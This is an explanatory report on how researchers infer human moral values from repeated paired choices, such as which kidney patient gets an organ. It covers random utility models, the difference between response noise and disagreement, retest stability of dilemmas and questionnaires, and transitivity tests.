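# Learning human values from moral choices: noise, disagreement and sample size

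## How values are inferred from choices, and what can go wrong

One way to give an automated system moral standards is to learn them from people. Researchers ask a group of people to make concrete moral choices, record what each person picks, and fit a statistical model that reproduces those picks as closely as possible. The fitted model then guides a machine that makes the same kind of choices. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) list uses that include driverless cars facing an unavoidable crash and the allocation of donor kidneys and food donations. A closely related method shapes how chatbots respond to prompts.

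The main alternative to learning values from choices is to pick an ethical theory and program it in. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, give the usual objection: ethicists support many theories, there is no agreed way to justify insisting on one, and the theories are too vague to implement. Learning from choices avoids that problem, but people often answer the same moral question differently on different days, and they disagree with one another. The inferred values therefore depend on how many people the researchers asked, how many answers each person gave, and how the researchers combined the answers. A larger survey corrects some of the resulting errors but doesn't affect others.

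### The procedure in one case

Freedman and colleagues carried out the whole procedure, from the first survey to a working algorithm. They studied kidney exchange, in which patients who have a willing but medically incompatible donor swap donors with one another. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that yields the most transplants. Often several sets tie, so the algorithm needs a way to choose among them.

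The researchers first asked 100 people which facts about a patient the policy morally ought to consider, and which it ought not to. People most often said it should consider age (80 mentions for, 10 against), followed by health-related behaviour such as drinking, and then general health. The researchers gave each of these attributes two values, for instance 30 or 70 years old, which makes eight possible patients and 28 pairs. For each of the 28 pairs, a new group of 289 people then chose which patient should get the only kidney.

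That produced 8,092 answers, which the researchers used to fit one score per patient type. The 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other illness received a score of 1. The same patient with skin cancer in remission received 0.236, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission received 0.003. The follow-up paper *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) notes that the original study pooled every respondent's comparisons into a single set of scores. The step of combining people is easy to miss because it happened inside the fitting.

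Finally, the algorithm used the scores, but only to break ties. In simulations of five years of matching, the old and new versions both matched about 62% of patients. The new one matched the highest-scoring type of patient nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring type. Freedman and colleagues called this a proof of concept and advised against using their weights on real patients.

### From answers to scores

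Between the recorded answers and the fitted scores stands an assumption about how people choose. A random utility model assumes that a person attaches a value to each option, that this value wobbles from moment to moment, and that the person picks whichever option stands higher at that moment. The formula depends on the shape of the wobble. If it follows the familiar bell curve, with the same spread for every option, the result is the Thurstone-Mosteller model, as *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) works out. If it follows the Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve, the difference between two wobbles has a logistic distribution and the result is the Bradley-Terry model, which most work in this field uses. Call the steady part of each value its score, *a* for option A and *b* for option B. Then

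P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Equivalently, the logarithm of the odds of choosing A equals the score gap, *a* − *b*. A few values show how the formula behaves:

| Score gap (*a* − *b*) | Chance of choosing A | Chance that two separate answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 39% |
| 2 | 88% | 21% |
| 3 | 95% | 9% |

The last column shows the chance that a person asked the same question twice will choose A once and B once, even though her values stay the same. At a gap of 1, she still contradicts herself about four times in ten, because the options are close enough for small fluctuations to change her answer. A different answer is therefore weak evidence that her values have changed, especially when the options are close.

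Freedman and colleagues write the formula differently, as one patient's score divided by the sum of both patients' scores. Their scores are the exponentials of the ones used here, so their scores of 1 and 0.236 correspond to a gap of about 1.4, and the model predicts that 81% of choices between those two patients go to the first. They warn that the ratio of the scores reflects how reliably people prefer the first patient and does not mean that this patient's life matters four times as much. Misreading the ratio would have done little harm in their application, since the algorithm matched nearly the same patients when they replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order.

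Most studies build each score from features. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) models the log-odds of choosing one kidney patient over another as a weighted sum of the differences between them, such as years of life gained and number of dependents. The model can then use a few weights to predict choices for millions of possible pairs, including pairs nobody has judged. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) did the same with answers from the Moral Machine, a very large online survey about driverless cars. Its model adds up a value for each pedestrian on a side, then subtracts penalties if saving that side means swerving or if the pedestrians are crossing illegally.

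An inherent limitation of the formula is that two-way choices reveal only the value gap divided by the size of the noise, as *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows. The gap itself is not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited answers of this kind would not determine it. For example, suppose one person feels strongly that A should get the kidney but answers erratically, and another feels half as strongly but answers with half the noise. Both choose A 73% of the time.

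So far, the randomness has been within one person. The economist Daniel McFadden, who turned random utility into a practical statistical tool, explains in Access Magazine that choice probabilities can also arise from a distribution of tastes across people. Each person may always choose the same way, and the percentages then describe how many people choose each option. The same equation fits both situations, which is convenient for prediction but makes it hard to tell what the percentages mean.

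### Noise, disagreement and bias

The second study by Boerstler and colleagues illustrates the difference with a question about which of two patients should get a kidney. Patient A would gain 10 years of life from the transplant, has one elderly dependent, has waited five years, could work 20 hours a week afterwards and is underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years, has no elderly dependents, has waited three years, could work 40 hours a week and is obese. The researchers asked 52 people this question twice per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the layout.

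Participants chose Patient A 52.9% of the time. This could happen if nobody had a firm view and everyone picked almost at random, or if about 53% of people always chose A and the rest always chose B. Asking each person the same question repeatedly helps distinguish these cases. A person's dominant response is the answer they give most often, and response stability is the share of their answers that match it, from 50% to 100%. Stability would average roughly 60% in the first case, because chance alone gives one option a small lead over ten or twenty repeats, and 100% in the second. Boerstler and colleagues found 86.4%. The typical participant clearly favoured one patient but occasionally chose the other, and participants disagreed about which patient to favour.

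A person may answer the same question differently at different times even though nothing relevant has changed. This variation is called response noise. It is distinct from heterogeneity, which means lasting differences between people in what they judge right or how they weigh considerations.

Bias is an error that points the same way in many answers, so averaging does not cancel it. If the screen had always shown Patient A on the left, and tired people tended to click left, A's share would have been too high in every session, however many people responded. Boerstler and colleagues swapped sides at random to prevent this. Freedman and colleagues concede that their first survey probably biased people toward naming age, because its instructions mentioned age as an example of something a policy might consider.

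Layout effects are easier to classify as errors than the effect of Patient B's weight. If many respondents count his obesity against him, one researcher may treat this as a value and another as a prejudice that the respondents themselves would reject on reflection. Bias can only be defined relative to some standard, and people also disagree about which standard to apply to moral questions.

Readers may know another vocabulary for all this. Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise*, the 2021 book they wrote with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, compare judgement to target shooting. Shots that cluster below and to the left of the bullseye show bias; shots scattered all over the target show noise. They then divide the scatter, using criminal judges as the example. One judge is harsher than another on average (level noise). The same judge is harsher on a bad day than on a good one (occasion noise). And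 two judges would rank the same ten cases in a different order of seriousness, because one is moved by a vulnerable victim and the other by a repeat offence (pattern noise). *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), which applies the book to cancer treatment, gives its two equations:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

In this accounting, occasion noise is a part of pattern noise and corresponds to response noise in this report. Level noise and the lasting part of pattern noise together correspond to heterogeneity. A forced choice between two kidney patients can't reveal how harsh a person is in general, since exactly one patient gets the kidney either way. General harshness does affect the answers when people rate how wrong an act is, or say whether they would sacrifice one person to save five.

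The terms used in *Noise* carry over to surveys of values, but its attitude to disagreement does not. *Noise* is about judgements that ought to agree. A defendant's sentence should not depend on which judge hears the case, so every difference between judges counts as error. In a survey of values, a lasting difference between two respondents may be what the researcher set out to find. Sibony and Sunstein partly acknowledge this when they say that pattern noise reflects people's values, preferences and tastes. Averaging it away, as they recommend for hiring or medicine, is therefore a moral decision as well as a statistical one.

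In Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman says that noise is a statistical phenomenon and that nobody can identify it in a particular judgement. A researcher with one answer per question therefore cannot tell which answers are noisy. If she fits a model of a person's weights and labels every departure from it as noise, she may mislabel answers that reflect ways of weighing things that the model leaves out.

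### Three things one might want to learn

How much any of this matters depends on what the model is for, and the literature has at least three purposes in view.

Sometimes the goal is to learn one person's values, for example so that a system can decide as a particular doctor would. This requires many answers from the doctor, with some questions asked more than once. Other people's answers can help only to the extent that they resemble the doctor's. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) found that a model trained on everyone's choices about who should receive a kidney predicted individuals' choices less well than models trained on each person separately. One would expect a difference in this direction, but the pooled model was also of a different type, which may explain part of the gap.

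A second target is the spread of values in a population, meaning how many people put years of life first, how many put waiting time first, and how far apart they are. Measuring this takes many people and more than one answer from each. With single answers, we couldn't tell whether the 53-to-47 split above came from two groups with opposing priorities or from many undecided people.

The third is a single collective verdict, such as one set of tie-breaking weights for a national exchange. This requires an aggregation rule, which turns many people's judgements into one ranking or decision, and the choice of rule determines what data are needed. Suppose 60 out of 100 people favour A with a score gap of 2 and the other 40 favour B with a gap of 4. If each person answers once, A wins about 54% of the answers. Yet the average score favours B, because the minority cares more. (This makes the large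 assumption that one person's scores are comparable with another's.) Asking a million people instead of a hundred would only confirm the 54%. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) builds on a more general result by Gölz and colleagues (2025), that with one comparison per person, no number of people is enough to recover the ranking by average utility. Repeated comparisons from the same person make it possible. A researcher who only wants to know which option wins more votes doesn't need them.

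### An answer is evidence of a value

All three targets are distinct from the answers people give and have to be inferred from them. Boerstler and colleagues imagine a doctor who says one day that a district should share medical resources equally among hospitals, and the next day that it should treat as many patients as possible. Her attention may have lapsed on one of the days, or she may have changed her mind, for good or bad reasons, or had no settled view. Keswani and colleagues argue that a system should follow a considered change of view but ignore a lapse of attention. They also argue that records of choices alone rarely show which has occurred.

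Even when a tie is recorded perfectly, it can reflect either of two states of mind. Flanigan and Si contrast choosing whether a trolley hits a plastic bag or an old sandwich with choosing whether it hits your mother or 1,000 strangers. A person has no reason to prefer either option in the first case, and overwhelming reasons for both in the second. A Bradley-Terry model represents only the net difference between the reasons, so if they balance, it assigns both cases a gap of zero and gives each answer a 50% chance.

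In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argue that a person's choices don't reveal their values, even if we prefer the simplest explanation. Someone who picks Patient B may value B more and choose well, or value A more and choose badly, and both explanations fit the same record of choices. Deciding between them requires an assumption about how people err. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that mistakes are random, favour neither side, and become rarer as the gap in value between the options widens.

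## Asking the same people again: moral dilemmas and questionnaires

Researchers can partly test the Bradley-Terry assumption about mistakes by asking the same people the same moral questions on several occasions and seeing how often, and on which questions, their answers change. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, found only one earlier study that directly addressed how stable moral judgements are over time, and then ran their own.

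### Six dilemmas, a week apart

They used sacrificial dilemmas, stories in which someone can save several people by causing the death of one. In one, called Gas, a visitor to a chemical plant can push a switch that diverts poisonous gas from a room with five workers into a room with one. In another, Transplant, a surgeon can kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Participants rated whether the person should act on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", with "neither" in the middle. Six to eight days later they rated the same six stories in the same order. The researchers changed only the characters' names, so that fewer people would recognise the stories and repeat their earlier ratings. After removing everyone who failed an attention check in either round, they had 288 participants, nearly all of them British.

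About half of the ratings (49%) changed, by nearly two points on average. Roughly half of those changes stayed on the same side of the scale, for example from "definitely" to a weaker yes. But 14% of all ratings crossed the midpoint, meaning that the person switched between saying the agent should act and saying the agent should not. These ratings moved by 3.6 points on average, more than half the length of the scale, so most of them were not shifts from a weak yes to a weak no. Another 11% of all ratings moved onto or off the midpoint.

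If we ignore the midpoint, we can roughly estimate response stability from the crossing rate of 14%. If everyone gives their dominant response with the same probability *p*, two answers differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which equals 14% when *p* is about 92%. If instead 28% of people answer by coin toss and the rest always give the same answer, the crossing rate is also 14%, but average stability is 86%. Any other mixture that produces a 14% crossing rate has an average stability between these two figures. The kidney question in the previous section had a stability of 86.4%, which is at the lower end of this range.

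The crossing rate also varied by story. It was 20% for Gas, 16% for the two stories about a shark and a group of hostages, and 8% for Transplant. The review *Noise in Cognition* distinguishes lapses, in which people give an answer they did not intend, from noise in the estimates behind the answer, which makes answers more variable when the options are close in value. Lapses should affect all six stories about equally, so even if every crossing in Transplant was a lapse, lapses would explain only 8 of the 20 percentage points for Gas. The rest depends on the story, which is what we would expect if people waver most when the considerations nearly balance. This evidence is only suggestive, because Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did not separately measure how close each choice felt.

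Many participants crossed the midpoint on one or two stories, so the changes did not come mostly from a careless few. Of the 288 people, 46% never crossed, 33% did so on one story, 16% on two and about 5% on more than two. If everyone had the same 14% chance of crossing on every story, the figures would be about 40%, 40%, 16% and 4%, so some people were evidently steadier than others.

### What a retest correlation measures

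Psychologists usually report stability as a test-retest correlation. In this study it averaged 0.66 and ranged from 0.55 to 0.74 across the six stories. If each rating consists of a lasting personal view plus fresh noise, the correlation equals the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences in people's lasting views. Under that assumption, about two thirds of the variance in a single round was heterogeneity and one third was response noise.

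Because the correlation is a ratio, it depends on how much people disagree with each other as well as on how much each person wavers. Transplant had the fewest changed ratings of any story, yet its correlation was 0.61, below the average. This is probably because most participants gave it similar ratings, which left little lasting disagreement between them. A shift that everyone shares doesn't lower the correlation. If every participant's rating rose by exactly one point in the second week, the correlation would be 1.

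The earlier study, by Helzer and colleagues (2017), also produced a correlation of 0.66. As Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong describe it, participants said yes or no to five actions in sacrificial dilemmas and answered again at least eight days later. Helzer and colleagues then correlated each person's average answer in the two sessions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong call their own result a replication, but their figure is for single answers, and averaging cancels some of the noise. If one general attitude lay behind a person's answers to all five dilemmas, a correlation of 0.66 for single answers would become about 0.91 for the averages. If the five answers were unrelated, averaging would not raise the correlation. The real case is presumably in between, so single answers were probably less stable in the earlier study than in the later one. The yes/no format may be responsible, since even a small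 change of mind can reverse the answer of someone who is nearly undecided.

Sacrificial dilemmas deliberately set one moral concern against another, so Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong wondered whether people's judgments about them are unusually unstable. They compared their figures with retests of questionnaires, especially the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how much weight people give to harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, partly by asking whether they agree with statements such as "Justice is the most important requirement for a society." *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020), a master's thesis based on the same dilemma data, gives the details of the comparison studies. Graham and colleagues (2011) retested 123 students after about five weeks. Curry and colleagues (2019) retested 137 older people after a month and also gave them a second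 questionnaire, Morality-as-Cooperation. Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith (2019) questioned 127 people three times over three and a half years, and Rehren reanalysed their answers.

| Study | What people judged | Gap | Test-retest correlation | Answers that changed sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong | Six dilemmas, one by one | 6–8 days | 0.55–0.74 | 8–20% |
| Helzer and colleagues | Average of five dilemmas | At least 8 days | 0.66 | – |
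| Graham and colleagues | Moral Foundations, scores | 37 days | 0.68–0.82 | – |
| Curry and colleagues | Moral Foundations, scores | 1 month | 0.46–0.75 | – |
| Curry and colleagues | Morality-as-Cooperation, scores | 1 month | 0.66–0.87 | – |
| Hatemi and colleagues | Moral Foundations, single statements | 2.5 years | 0.68–0.73 | 13–20% |
| Hatemi and colleagues | Moral Foundations, single statements | 1 year | 0.73–0.83 | 10–15% |

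The dilemmas fall in the middle of the range for stability. Rehren had predicted that they would be less stable than the questionnaires, but the data did not support this. The table also shows how much retest correlations depend on the instrument and the sample. The same questionnaire, after nearly the same gap, gave clearly lower correlations in Curry's sample than in Graham's. Careless answers can't fully explain this difference, because Curry's participants were much more consistent on the other questionnaire.

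The length of the gap seems to matter little. People changed sides about as often over two and a half years as they did over one week, whereas steady drift in their views would produce many more changes over the longer gap. The comparison is loose, because the questions and the people differ, and people who stay in a study for years may be unusually steady. Within the long study, correlations were higher across the one-year gap than across the gap of two and a half years. This may reflect drift, but the one-year gap was also the one between the second and third rounds, and people may answer more consistently as the questions become familiar. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also ran three rounds, and their average correlation rose from 0.66 between the first two to 0.74 between the last two, although both gaps were a week.

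Some moral opinions may still be firmer than others. Luttrell and Togans (2020) examined whether attitudes are more stable over time when people regard them as rooted in moral concerns. Their combined analysis supports this, though the size of the effect seems to vary by topic.

### Did people change their minds for reasons?

An answer may change because the person has come to a better view, rather than because of noise. They may have thought about the surgeon dilemma during the week or talked to a friend. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong ran the third round, with 241 of the original participants, to find out how often this had happened.

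They reasoned that a change of mind based on reasons should last. Instead, participants who had changed their rating of a story between the first two rounds were more likely to change it again before the third, with an odds ratio of 3.11. The odds ratio would be about that size if, for example, 30% of the previously steady ratings changed and 57% of the previously changed ones did. For ratings that crossed the midpoint, the odds ratio was 4.94.

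Noise would produce this pattern, because a person whose considerations nearly balance keeps wavering, while a person with a firm view gives the same rating every time. But we can't tell from the odds ratio how much of the change was noise. It could be well above 1 even if a fifth of the changes were reasoned and permanent and the rest were wavering. The ratio also doesn't reflect the direction of the changes, so a participant who moves from 2 to 4 to 6 as she thinks the problem through counts the same as one who moves from 2 to 4 and back to 2.

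Rehren's thesis contains a more informative test, which apparently does take direction into account. He related each participant's change in one interval to their change in the other and found a slope of −0.39, meaning that a move in one direction tended to go with a smaller move back. We can compare this with what different explanations predict. Suppose each rating is a person's current view plus fresh noise with variance σ², and the view itself undergoes lasting changes with variance τ² per week. The change from one week to the next then has variance 2σ² + τ². Two successive changes share the noise of the middle round, with opposite signs, so their covariance is −σ² and

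slope = −σ² / (2σ² + τ²)

The slope is −0.5 if none of the change lasts and 0 if all of it does. A slope of −0.39 therefore implies that lasting change makes up 1 − (2 × 0.39), or 22%, of the variance in the changes. For the questionnaire that Hatemi and colleagues repeated over several years, the slope was −0.32 and the same calculation gives 36%, which is plausible because people had far longer to develop new views. These figures are rough, since they assume equal noise in every round and no moods that persist from one week to the next. They are still consistent with most week-to-week change being noise and a minority being lasting.

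A change in a participant's rating can last even if no reasoning produced it. Rehren concedes that a reasoned change can also be short-lived, because a participant might change her rating for a good reason, reflect further, and change it back for another. He says his tests could therefore have supported the idea of reasoned change but can't refute it.

In the third round, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also asked participants whether they had changed their mind about at least one story after thinking about it or discussing it, and 16.2% said they had. These participants made 16% to 17% of all rating changes and about 19% of the midpoint crossings, so the researchers conclude that reasoned changes were only a small part of the total. Even these figures may overstate reasoned changes, because they attribute every change by these participants to reasons, even if someone had reconsidered only one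 story. However, the group's share of the changes is almost the same as its share of the participants, which means that people who reported a reasoned change of mind changed their ratings about as often as everyone else. This suggests that the reports are weak evidence, in either direction, about why ratings changed. The researchers also note that people often misjudge the causes of their own judgements.

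They also checked whether reflective or open-minded people changed their judgements more often, as they might if the changes were based on reasons. Scores on three standard tests of thinking style predicted changes very weakly or not at all. Rehren suggests a better experiment, which would give some participants arguments against their own judgements between rounds and see whether they changed more than the rest.

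### Is the instability only in the survey?

People's real moral judgements may be steady even when their survey answers change, because the surveys measure them badly. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong take this possibility seriously, and cite critics who argue that participants don't engage with hypothetical dilemmas as they would with real ones. The researchers argue that the amount of error we can tolerate depends on the purpose. Measuring to the nearest centimetre is accurate enough for building a garden shed but not a spaceship. Some psychologists classify a person as utilitarian or not from a single sacrificial dilemma, and about one participant in seven would switch category a week later. The researchers consider that unacceptable whatever the cause.

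The cause of the noise affects what an average of repeated answers represents, though not how noisy the data are. If the noise comes from inattention, averaging recovers a person's steady view. If her judgement itself fluctuates, the average combines different views, and it isn't obvious that a machine should treat the more frequent one as her real opinion.

Retests also miss any measurement error that repeats. In the footbridge story, pushing a large man in front of a runaway railway car will stop it and save five people. A participant who doubts that this would work will doubt it again next week, so their answers will look stable even though they are answering a different question from the one the researchers asked. The wording of a question can have a similar effect. *Beyond Trolleyology* reports that people are more sensitive to moral norms when they judge whether an action is acceptable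 than when they say whether they would do it. A retest with the same wording will not reveal this difference.

### Noise that several answers share

The noise discussed so far affects single answers, but noise may also affect several answers at once. Surdina and Sanborn (2017) looked for this in *Temporal variability in moral value judgement*. They gave 80 psychology students the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, with four extra questions, six times in a session of about 25 minutes. The students answered by moving a slider, which made it hard to reproduce an earlier answer from memory. Fourteen failed the built-in checks, leaving 66. Answers shifted somewhat after the first run, when the questions were new, and then settled, so Surdina and Sanborn left the first run out of their models. They subtracted each student's average on each question and modelled what remained.

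All of their models add separate noise to every answer. The simplest also adds one random shift per student per run, which moves all the answers up or down together, as if the student were dragging the slider a little further to the right this time. Others add shifts for particular kinds of question. The researchers compared the models by BIC, a score that falls with better fit and rises with extra parameters, so lower is better.

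| Shifts in each run, besides separate noise on every answer | BIC |
|---|---|
| One common shift only | 70,960 |
| Common shift, plus one for harm and fairness and an independent one for loyalty, authority and purity | 70,951 |
| The same two extra shifts, allowed to be correlated | 70,960 |
| Common shift, plus five independent ones, one per foundation | 70,993 |
| The same five extra shifts, allowed to be correlated | 71,058 |

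The best of the five models has two extra processes. It beats the simplest by nine points, which statisticians would usually call strong evidence, though only about how these five compare. Surdina and Sanborn conclude that moral values themselves vary from moment to moment, because imprecise use of a slider would not produce variation grouped by moral topic. Another possible explanation is that questions about loyalty, authority and purity are similar, so a student who has just answered one may adjust her next answer to match. Her answers would then move together within a run even if her values stayed the same. The sample was also small and uniform, with an average age of 19 and nine women to every man.

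Of the five models, the one with the best BIC treats answers about harm and fairness as independent of answers about loyalty, authority and purity. In the most elaborate model, students who leaned further towards harm and fairness in one run leaned away from loyalty, authority and purity, which would mean that people are sometimes slightly more liberal and sometimes slightly more conservative. But this model has the worst BIC of the five. The paper's text says its BIC is lower than its rivals', but the paper's own figures contradict this.

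If noise is shared within a session, there is a limit to what a long questionnaire can achieve. Let *s*² be the variance of the shared shift and *n*² the variance of the separate noise on each answer. The average of *k* answers from one session then has noise variance

*s*² + *n*²/*k*

Asking more questions in the same session shrinks only the second term. Only another session, with a new shift, reduces both. Commonly used random utility models treat the noise on every answer as independent, so a researcher who fits one to a single long session with one person will be too confident about that person's weights, by an amount that depends on *s*². Surdina and Sanborn found that scores moved little within their half hour, but shifts between days could well be larger.

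### Ordered preferences behind noisy answers

A more damaging possibility is that a person's answers reflect no consistent preference. The usual test is whether her preferences are transitive, meaning that whenever she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. Every model that assigns scores to options depends on this condition. If she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can represent her preferences, because A's score would have to be higher than itself.

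Noise makes the condition hard to test because it creates circles by accident. Suppose a person's values are perfectly ordered, with A scoring one point above B and B one point above C. She chooses A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. If she answers each of the three questions once, she will produce a circle about 13% of the time. Researchers therefore ask each question repeatedly and define preference by frequency. *CurmElo*, a paper on deriving rankings from forced choices, explains that under this definition a person prefers A to B if she chooses A at least half the time.

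In *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, researchers applied such a test to the moral choices of 28 individuals, analysing each person separately. They compared three models:

- The weak utility model says that each person has one fixed, transitive ranking and that her choices reflect it with noise. She may choose against her ranking often, as long as she does so less than half the time on any question.
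- A stricter version adds a low ceiling on how often she may choose against her ranking.
- The general random utility model says that the ranking itself varies. At any moment the person has some transitive ranking, but it may be a different one the next time she answers.

The last of these, the random utility model, still restricts her choices. Any ranking that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C. So if she ranks A above B 90% of the time and B above C 90% of the time, both must hold at once at least 80% of the time, and she must choose A over C at least that often. The weak utility model would require only 50%. But when the first two figures are 70%, random utility requires 40% and weak utility still requires 50%, so neither model is simply a looser form of the other. In a commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences* by Kalenscher and colleagues, Brown, Davis-Stober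 and Regenwetter (2015) describe two criteria of this kind as well established.

The choices of all 28 people were consistent with both the weak utility model and the general random utility model. The version with tight error limits performed poorly, as one would expect if noise depends on how close the options are. Suppose the limit is 10%. The person with a one-point gap between A and B chooses B 27% of the time, which exceeds the limit even though her ranking is orderly. A low limit makes sense for careless slips, which should be rare on every question, but close moral choices produce far more contrary answers.

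The other two models scored perfectly partly because they allow so many patterns of choice. With three options there are eight possible patterns of majority choice, and only two are circles, so someone with no ranking at all would usually pass the weak utility test. The test is harder to pass with more options. With five, only 120 of the 1,024 possible patterns are free of circles. The researchers also used Bayesian model selection, which corrects for this by penalising a model for allowing patterns that don't occur, and it favoured the general random utility model. A sample of 28 also can't rule out exceptions. If one person in ten had circular moral preferences, a sample of this size would contain none of them about 5% of the time.

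Studies outside morality have found similar results. Regenwetter and Dana re-examined data from many experiments designed to produce circular choices and found them consistent with transitive preferences. In *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, people with damage to a lower-middle part of the brain's frontal lobes chose between pairs of artworks, brands and gambles, fifteen times for each pair. Their choices were unstable, but all of them fitted a probabilistic model of transitive preference. Instability and intransitivity are therefore separate properties and have to be measured separately.

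Choices can pass a transitivity test and still not fit the Bradley-Terry model. If a person chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model predicts she will choose A over C 84% of the time, while the weak utility model allows anything from 50% up. The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that her choice between two options doesn't depend on which others are in the set. *Scaling preferences using probabilistic choice models* says this assumption can easily fail when some options resemble one another. Two kidney patients who differ only in age may be easier to compare than two who differ in everything, even if the gap between their scores is the same.

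Some philosophers would question the test's importance. Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, argues that rationality requires transitive preferences only in some cases. If he is right, people whose moral choices go in a circle may not be making a mistake, and a researcher who forces scores onto their answers would be correcting answers that needed no correction. The 28 participants showed no sign of choosing in circles.

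For people like them, asking the same question repeatedly can reveal a preference that single answers obscure. Someone who chooses A over B 73% of the time still chooses B more than a quarter of the time. If she answers five times, with independent noise each time, the majority will favour A 88% of the time.

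## Asking the same people again: who should get the kidney

Researchers who train machines on moral choices usually fit models to long series of paired choices, such as which of two patients should get a kidney, and seldom use dilemmas or questionnaires. In two papers, largely the same team repeated such choices with the same people, then checked whether the models fitted on different days matched.

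### How often the answers changed

Boerstler and colleagues ran two studies, each with up to ten sessions over two weeks and 60 pairs of kidney patients per session. Most pairs were random, but six were repeated in every session. Study One described each patient by decades of life gained, child dependents, drinks per day and serious crimes. Study Two used the five facts from the earlier example, such as waiting time and obesity. The researchers kept only people who gave at least 300 answers, which left 19 of 30 recruits in Study One and 52 of 82 in Study Two. People who stay may give steadier answers than people who leave, so the stability figures could be somewhat too high.

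In each study, the researchers designed three of the repeated pairs to be easy and three to be controversial. On the easy pairs, about 99% of all answers favoured the same patient, and response stability was also about 99%. On the controversial pairs in Study Two, stability was 85.8%, 86.4% and 87.9%. In Study One, two of the pairs meant to be controversial drew 92% agreement and had a stability of 94% to 95%. The third divided people 59 to 41 and had a stability of 89.7%.

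These averages combine people who answered consistently with people who wavered. If everyone facing the pair with 86.4% stability had the same 86.4% chance of giving their dominant response each time, only about 5% of people would give it 20 times out of 20, and 23% would give it ten times out of ten. But in the extended version of their paper, Boerstler and colleagues report that 15 participants, more than a quarter, gave the same answer every time on this pair, although most participants had seen it 20 times. On the pair with 87.9% stability, 23 participants gave the same answer every time. Only five of the 52 participants were perfectly stable on each of the six repeated pairs.

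### Close calls, not haste

The response times are evidence against careless clicking as the explanation for the changed answers. When Boerstler and colleagues looked only at answers that took at least nine seconds, average stability across the repeated pairs in Study Two was 92.1%, compared with 93.1% for all answers. On the controversial pairs, people were slower when they departed from their dominant response. For the pair that split people 53 to 47, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the others.

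The number of facts to compare doesn't explain the changes either. In one of the easy pairs, the patients differed in all five respects, as they did in the controversial pairs, and stability was still 99%. Unlike in the controversial pairs, most of the important facts in this pair favoured the same patient.

This suggests that people waver when the two patients seem about equally deserving. To test this, the researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each participant's answers and calculated the gap between the two patients' scores. On the controversial pairs, participants with larger gaps gave more stable answers, with a correlation of 0.43.

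The test is partly circular, because Boerstler and colleagues estimated each person's weights from all of that person's answers, including those to the repeated pairs. Someone who always chose Patient A in a repeated pair supplied up to 20 answers that enlarged the estimated gap. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani and colleagues avoided this by estimating the weights from the other pairs only. But a fitted score gap is the real gap divided by the person's noise, so an erratic person seems to find every choice close. Boerstler and colleagues dealt with this by rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall size. Keswani and colleagues' formula has no such step, although their regression does allow for some people being steadier than others in general. Each study avoids the other's main problem, and both found that people were less stable on close calls.

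If close calls cause most of the instability, a single answer is least reliable when the two patients are nearly equal. Yet these are the choices from which researchers learn most about how a person balances, say, five more years of life against two more years of waiting.

### Do people change how they decide?

A person might also change how she decides from one day to the next, for instance by giving waiting time more weight. Six repeated pairs give little evidence about this, so Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to all of a person's answers from each session. They used each model to predict a choice for every possible pair of patients (5.76 million pairs in Study Two), then counted how often two models of the same person predicted the same choice. The main models were random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees.

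The resulting percentages mean little without a comparison, so the researchers also compared models of different people, and models of an imaginary respondent who applied a fixed rule without error. In Study Two, this respondent gave the kidney to whoever had waited longer, broke ties by the number of elderly dependents, then by years of life gained, and so on down the list.

| Models compared | Answers used to fit each model | Agreement, Study One | Agreement, Study Two |
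|---|---|---|---|
| Two sessions of the same person | About 60 | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Two different people | 300 to 600 | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| Two sessions of the imaginary respondent | About 60 | 88.3% | 88.6% |

The imaginary respondent never changed, and yet models of two of its sessions disagreed on more than 11% of pairs. Sixty answers are too few to recover even a simple rule exactly. If each model gets a share *e* of the pairs wrong, and the errors of the two models are independent, then

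agreement = (1 − *e*)² + *e*²

An agreement of 88.6% implies that *e* is about 6%. For the real participants in Study Two, models from two sessions disagreed on 20.4% of pairs. More than half of that disagreement (11.4 percentage points) could have arisen even if the participants had been perfectly consistent. The comparison is approximate because real people's rules may be harder or easier to learn than an ordered list.

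Boerstler and colleagues take the remaining nine points as evidence that participants changed their decision-making between sessions. Response noise could produce the same result. A person whose weights never change will still waver on close pairs, so each session's model is trained on slightly different answers. To show that the weights had changed, the researchers would need to compare the participants with a simulated respondent who has fixed weights but wavers as often as they do.

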